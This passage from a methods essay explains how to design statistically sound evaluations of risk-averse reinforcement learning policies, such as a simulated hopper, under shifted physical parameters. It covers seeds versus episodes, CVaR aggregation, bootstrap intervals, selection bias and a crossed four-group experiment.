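For the hopper that falls in 5% of episodes, a half-width of 100 requires about 11,400 episodes. If its returns were normally distributed with the same overall standard deviation, about 420 would be enough. A short pilot may include no falls, which would make the estimate of $s$ far too small, so planning with an assumed, plausible fall rate is safer.

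Testing all policies on the same cases can reduce the number of episodes needed to compare them. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) tests every medical treatment policy on the same simulated patients with the same random numbers. If the returns of two policies have equal variance and a correlation of 0.75, estimating the difference in their averages equally precisely takes a quarter as many episodes as with independently drawn cases. The saving may be smaller for CVaR, because the two policies may have their worst episodes in different cases.

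### Episodes, seeds and parameter values

More episodes show more precisely how one trained policy behaves, but not whether another run of the same algorithm would produce a similar policy. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true average return between seeds and $\sigma$ the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. With $S$ seeds and $n$ episodes per seed, the standard error of the overall average is

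$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Sn}}.$$

For $\tau = 400$ and $\sigma = 500$, this gives:

| Seeds | Episodes per seed | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 180 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 179 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 92 |

Quadrupling the number of seeds halves the standard error, while running a hundred times as many episodes barely changes it. Researchers who treated the first row's 500 episodes as independent would report a standard error of only about 29.

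GS and colleagues trained one policy per algorithm, with a single seed. That suits their purpose, which is to help a customer decide whether to accept a finished policy. But their narrow intervals don't show which algorithm would produce the better policy in another training run.

CVaR also depends on how researchers combine results from different training seeds. Suppose nine of ten training runs produce policies that always return 3,000, and the tenth produces one that always returns 500. If researchers calculate CVaR at level 0.1 for each policy and average the results, they get 2,750. If they pool all the episodes first, they get 500, because the failed run supplies the entire worst tenth. The first number measures the average quality of the policies, while the second includes the risk of a failed training run. A company that can test a policy before using it should care more about the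 first.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied how much conclusions depend on the number of runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets of runs from the results. When they compared median scores, they needed 25 runs to reliably detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. Many published comparisons had used three or five runs.

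Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified bootstrap for results on several tasks. It resamples each task's runs with replacement, calculates the overall score, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of these scores forms the confidence interval. In their tests, the intervals were too narrow with three runs per task but worked well with about ten or more. When two methods' intervals overlap, they advise calculating an interval for the difference, because overlap doesn't show that the methods are equally good.

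Transfer experiments need a change to this procedure. A single trained hopper policy is usually tested at many masses, so its results at different masses are not independent. The bootstrap should therefore resample whole training runs and keep all the results of each run together. Resampling each mass separately would treat a run that is bad at every mass as several unrelated bad results, and make the interval for the average over masses too narrow.

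Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the *interquartile mean*, which drops the best and worst quarter of runs and averages the rest. It varies less than the median and resists outliers. For risk aversion, however, the failed runs may be what matters. In the example with one failed run out of ten, the interquartile mean is 3,000, the same as it would be without the failure. Their *performance profile* is more suitable because it plots the share of runs that exceed each score, so failed runs remain visible.

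Chen and colleagues' 2026 benchmark uses five seeds and 20 episodes per condition, with the same episodes for every method. This design is practical for averages over hundreds of conditions. But the worst tenth of 20 episodes is only two episodes, so a study of tails needs more episodes per condition and fewer conditions.

Variation between parameter values needs different treatment, because researchers usually choose the masses instead of drawing them at random. An unweighted average over five evenly spaced masses treats all five as equally important. It is better to report the result at each mass, and to average them only with weights that reflect how likely each mass is in use.

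### Choices made after seeing the shifted results

Enders and colleagues compared several values of $\beta$ directly on the shifted distributions. This is a good way to learn how the risk level affects robustness, but the best value then has an unfair advantage over the risk-neutral policy, as the best of several hyperparameter settings would. Running the same policies for more episodes won't remove this bias if most of the error comes from the seeds. The researchers need to retrain at the chosen level with new seeds and test again, preferably under different parameter changes.

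Picking the best seed has a similar effect and favours unreliable methods. If two methods have the same average but standard deviations between seeds of 100 and 600, the best of three runs will on average be about 420 points higher for the second method. A real user could select a run by its results in training conditions, as Enders and colleagues did, but not by its results at the test mass if that mass is meant to be unknown in advance.

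The same applies to when training stops. Some papers examined in the Atari study reported the highest score during training instead of the final one. One of them reported that an algorithm called CURL beat an older algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its score was far higher than CURL's published results.

Transfer studies can run into this problem when they monitor robustness during training. *UACER* (2025), for example, tests the policy across a range of parameters such as mass and friction every five rounds and averages the returns. The curve shows how robustness develops, but anyone who kept the policy from its highest point would be using the test to train. In its experiments with fixed datasets, *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, 2026) averages performance over the last quarter of training rather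 than choosing a single moment.

The range of test parameters can also determine which policy wins. Suppose researchers test 11 masses from 0.5 to 1.5 times the default. At the five masses from 0.8 to 1.2, the risk-averse policy trails by 20, 80, 100, 80 and 20 points. At each of the other six, it leads by 120. On average, it leads by 38 points over the full range but trails by 60 over the middle five masses. Both ranges sound reasonable, so a reader can't tell whether the researchers chose one because of the result.

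Researchers have less freedom in choosing which parameter ranges to test when they base them on measurements from real machines. Chen and colleagues found an execution delay of 83 milliseconds in recordings from the two-armed robot. They made this the second of four delay levels, so the test covers both milder and more severe conditions than the real one. Hand-picked ranges like those of Packer and colleagues can be fair to all the new methods, but they don't show how likely the changes are in practice.

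### Changing one parameter, several parameters or the simulator

A sweep over one parameter shows where a policy starts to fail and makes the cause easy to identify. But a heavier robot may also have weaker motors and slower reactions, and a policy that works under each change alone may fail when they occur together. Chen and colleagues tested the hopper while varying friction, body mass, motor strength, pushes, torque noise and command delays all at once, using ranges from an existing humanoid robot project. The two robust methods they tested both scored lower under the combination than under any single change, and both fell below half of their original score.

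Testing a full grid quickly takes a lot of computation, since five values for each of four parameters make 625 combinations. Researchers can instead draw 100 combinations at random and test every policy on the same ones. This gives a good estimate of average performance, but it can easily miss the worst combination. A trained adversary can search for bad cases more efficiently, though it may also miss the worst one. In the study of medical treatment policies, researchers train a new adversary against each finished policy and note that the resulting value may still be too optimistic.

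Testing many settings also increases the chance of a false guarantee. GS and colleagues tested nine settings, combining three values of mass with three of friction. If each setting had its own 90% limit and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one limit is wrong could be as high as 61%. They therefore used a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error of 10% by nine. Each limit then has a confidence level of 98.9%, and all nine hold together with a probability of at least 90%.

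When no robot is available, a second simulator can stand in for the real world. Hemo and colleagues use two versions of the same physics simulator and treat one as real. The other differs from it by small, medium or large amounts in properties such as gravity, friction and the length of body parts. Their method continues to learn from the "real" version, so their results don't measure transfer without further training, but others could use the same setup to measure it.

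Two versions of one simulator share the same equations, so neither can reproduce an effect those equations leave out, such as the worn gear that may have disturbed the real cart-pole in Muratore and colleagues' experiments. A different physics engine is a harder test because it may calculate contacts and motor forces differently, but it counts as only one change, however many episodes the policies run in it. Researchers should also train a reference policy in the second engine, since a transferred policy's low return may only mean that the task is harder there.

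### A crossed experiment

To separate the effect of risk aversion from that of training on varied parameters, researchers can train four groups of policies: risk-neutral and risk-averse policies in the nominal simulator, and the same two kinds across a range of parameters. For the hopper, torso mass and ground friction could each range from 0.8 to 1.2 times their default values. All four groups should use the same algorithm and amount of training, with $\alpha = 1$ for the risk-neutral groups.

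The first step is to choose the risk level. Researchers could try $\alpha$ at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, with five seeds each, and compare the results at masses of 0.7 and 1.3. They do this separately for fixed and varied training, and give the risk-neutral groups the same number of trials to choose their own settings. They then discard all these policies and write down the chosen settings, the main measures and the final tests.

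They then train 20 new policies per group, 80 in total, and run each one in the following tests. All values except the delays are multiples of the default.

| Test | Settings | Episodes per policy |
|---|---|---|
| Default | All parameters at 1.0 | 1,000 |
| Interpolation | Mass and friction drawn from 0.8 to 1.2 | 1,000 |
| Extrapolation | Mass at 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 and 1.5 | 4 × 1,000 |
| Unfamiliar parameters | Motor strength at 0.7 and 1.3, delays of one and two steps | 4 × 1,000 |
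| Joint shift | 100 random combinations of all four parameters | 100 × 20 |
| Second simulator | Default settings of another physics engine | 1,000 |

This makes 13,000 episodes per policy and just over a million overall. Motor strength and delay play no part in training or in the choice of $\alpha$, so they are the cleanest test of unexpected changes. The masses further out are a less independent test because the researchers chose $\alpha$ using masses in between.

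The earlier calculations show how many episodes to run. If CVaR has a standard deviation of 400 between seeds and the hopper falls in 5% of episodes, the standard error of a group's average CVaR over 20 seeds is about 151 with 100 episodes per policy and 97 with 1,000. Even unlimited episodes would only reduce it to about 89, so running more than 1,000 would bring little benefit. Far fewer are enough if a test has almost no randomness, for example because the policy always takes its most likely action.

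With 20 seeds per group, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 350 points in average return, or about 390 in CVaR. It would need about 28 seeds per group to detect a difference of 300 in average return. With five seeds per group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 700 or more.

Suppose the average returns at the extrapolated masses are as follows:

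| Training | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal simulator only | 1,500 | 1,700 |
| Varied mass and friction | 2,600 | 2,650 |

If the seeds vary as assumed, each difference between two groups has a 95% interval of about ±250. Varied training clearly helps, raising the risk-neutral return by 1,100. Risk aversion adds 200 with training in the nominal simulator and 50 with varied training, but both intervals include zero. Researchers who compared only the first and last groups would find an improvement of 1,150 and might credit all of it to their new risk-averse method.

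The benefit of risk aversion also appears to be 150 points smaller with varied training. But this comparison involves all four groups, so its interval is about ±350. Researchers would need twice as many seeds to measure this difference between two benefits as precisely as a difference between two groups.

For each test, the report should give the average return, CVaR at level 0.1, the rate of falls and the share of episodes in which the hopper covers a fixed distance, all with confidence intervals that treat each training run as one sample. To measure the avoidable gap, the researchers can train five more policies at each of the four extrapolated masses. The report should also list every risk level they tried and every test they dropped. They should publish the return of every episode with its seed and parameter values, so that readers can calculate results for other mass ranges or CVaR levels.
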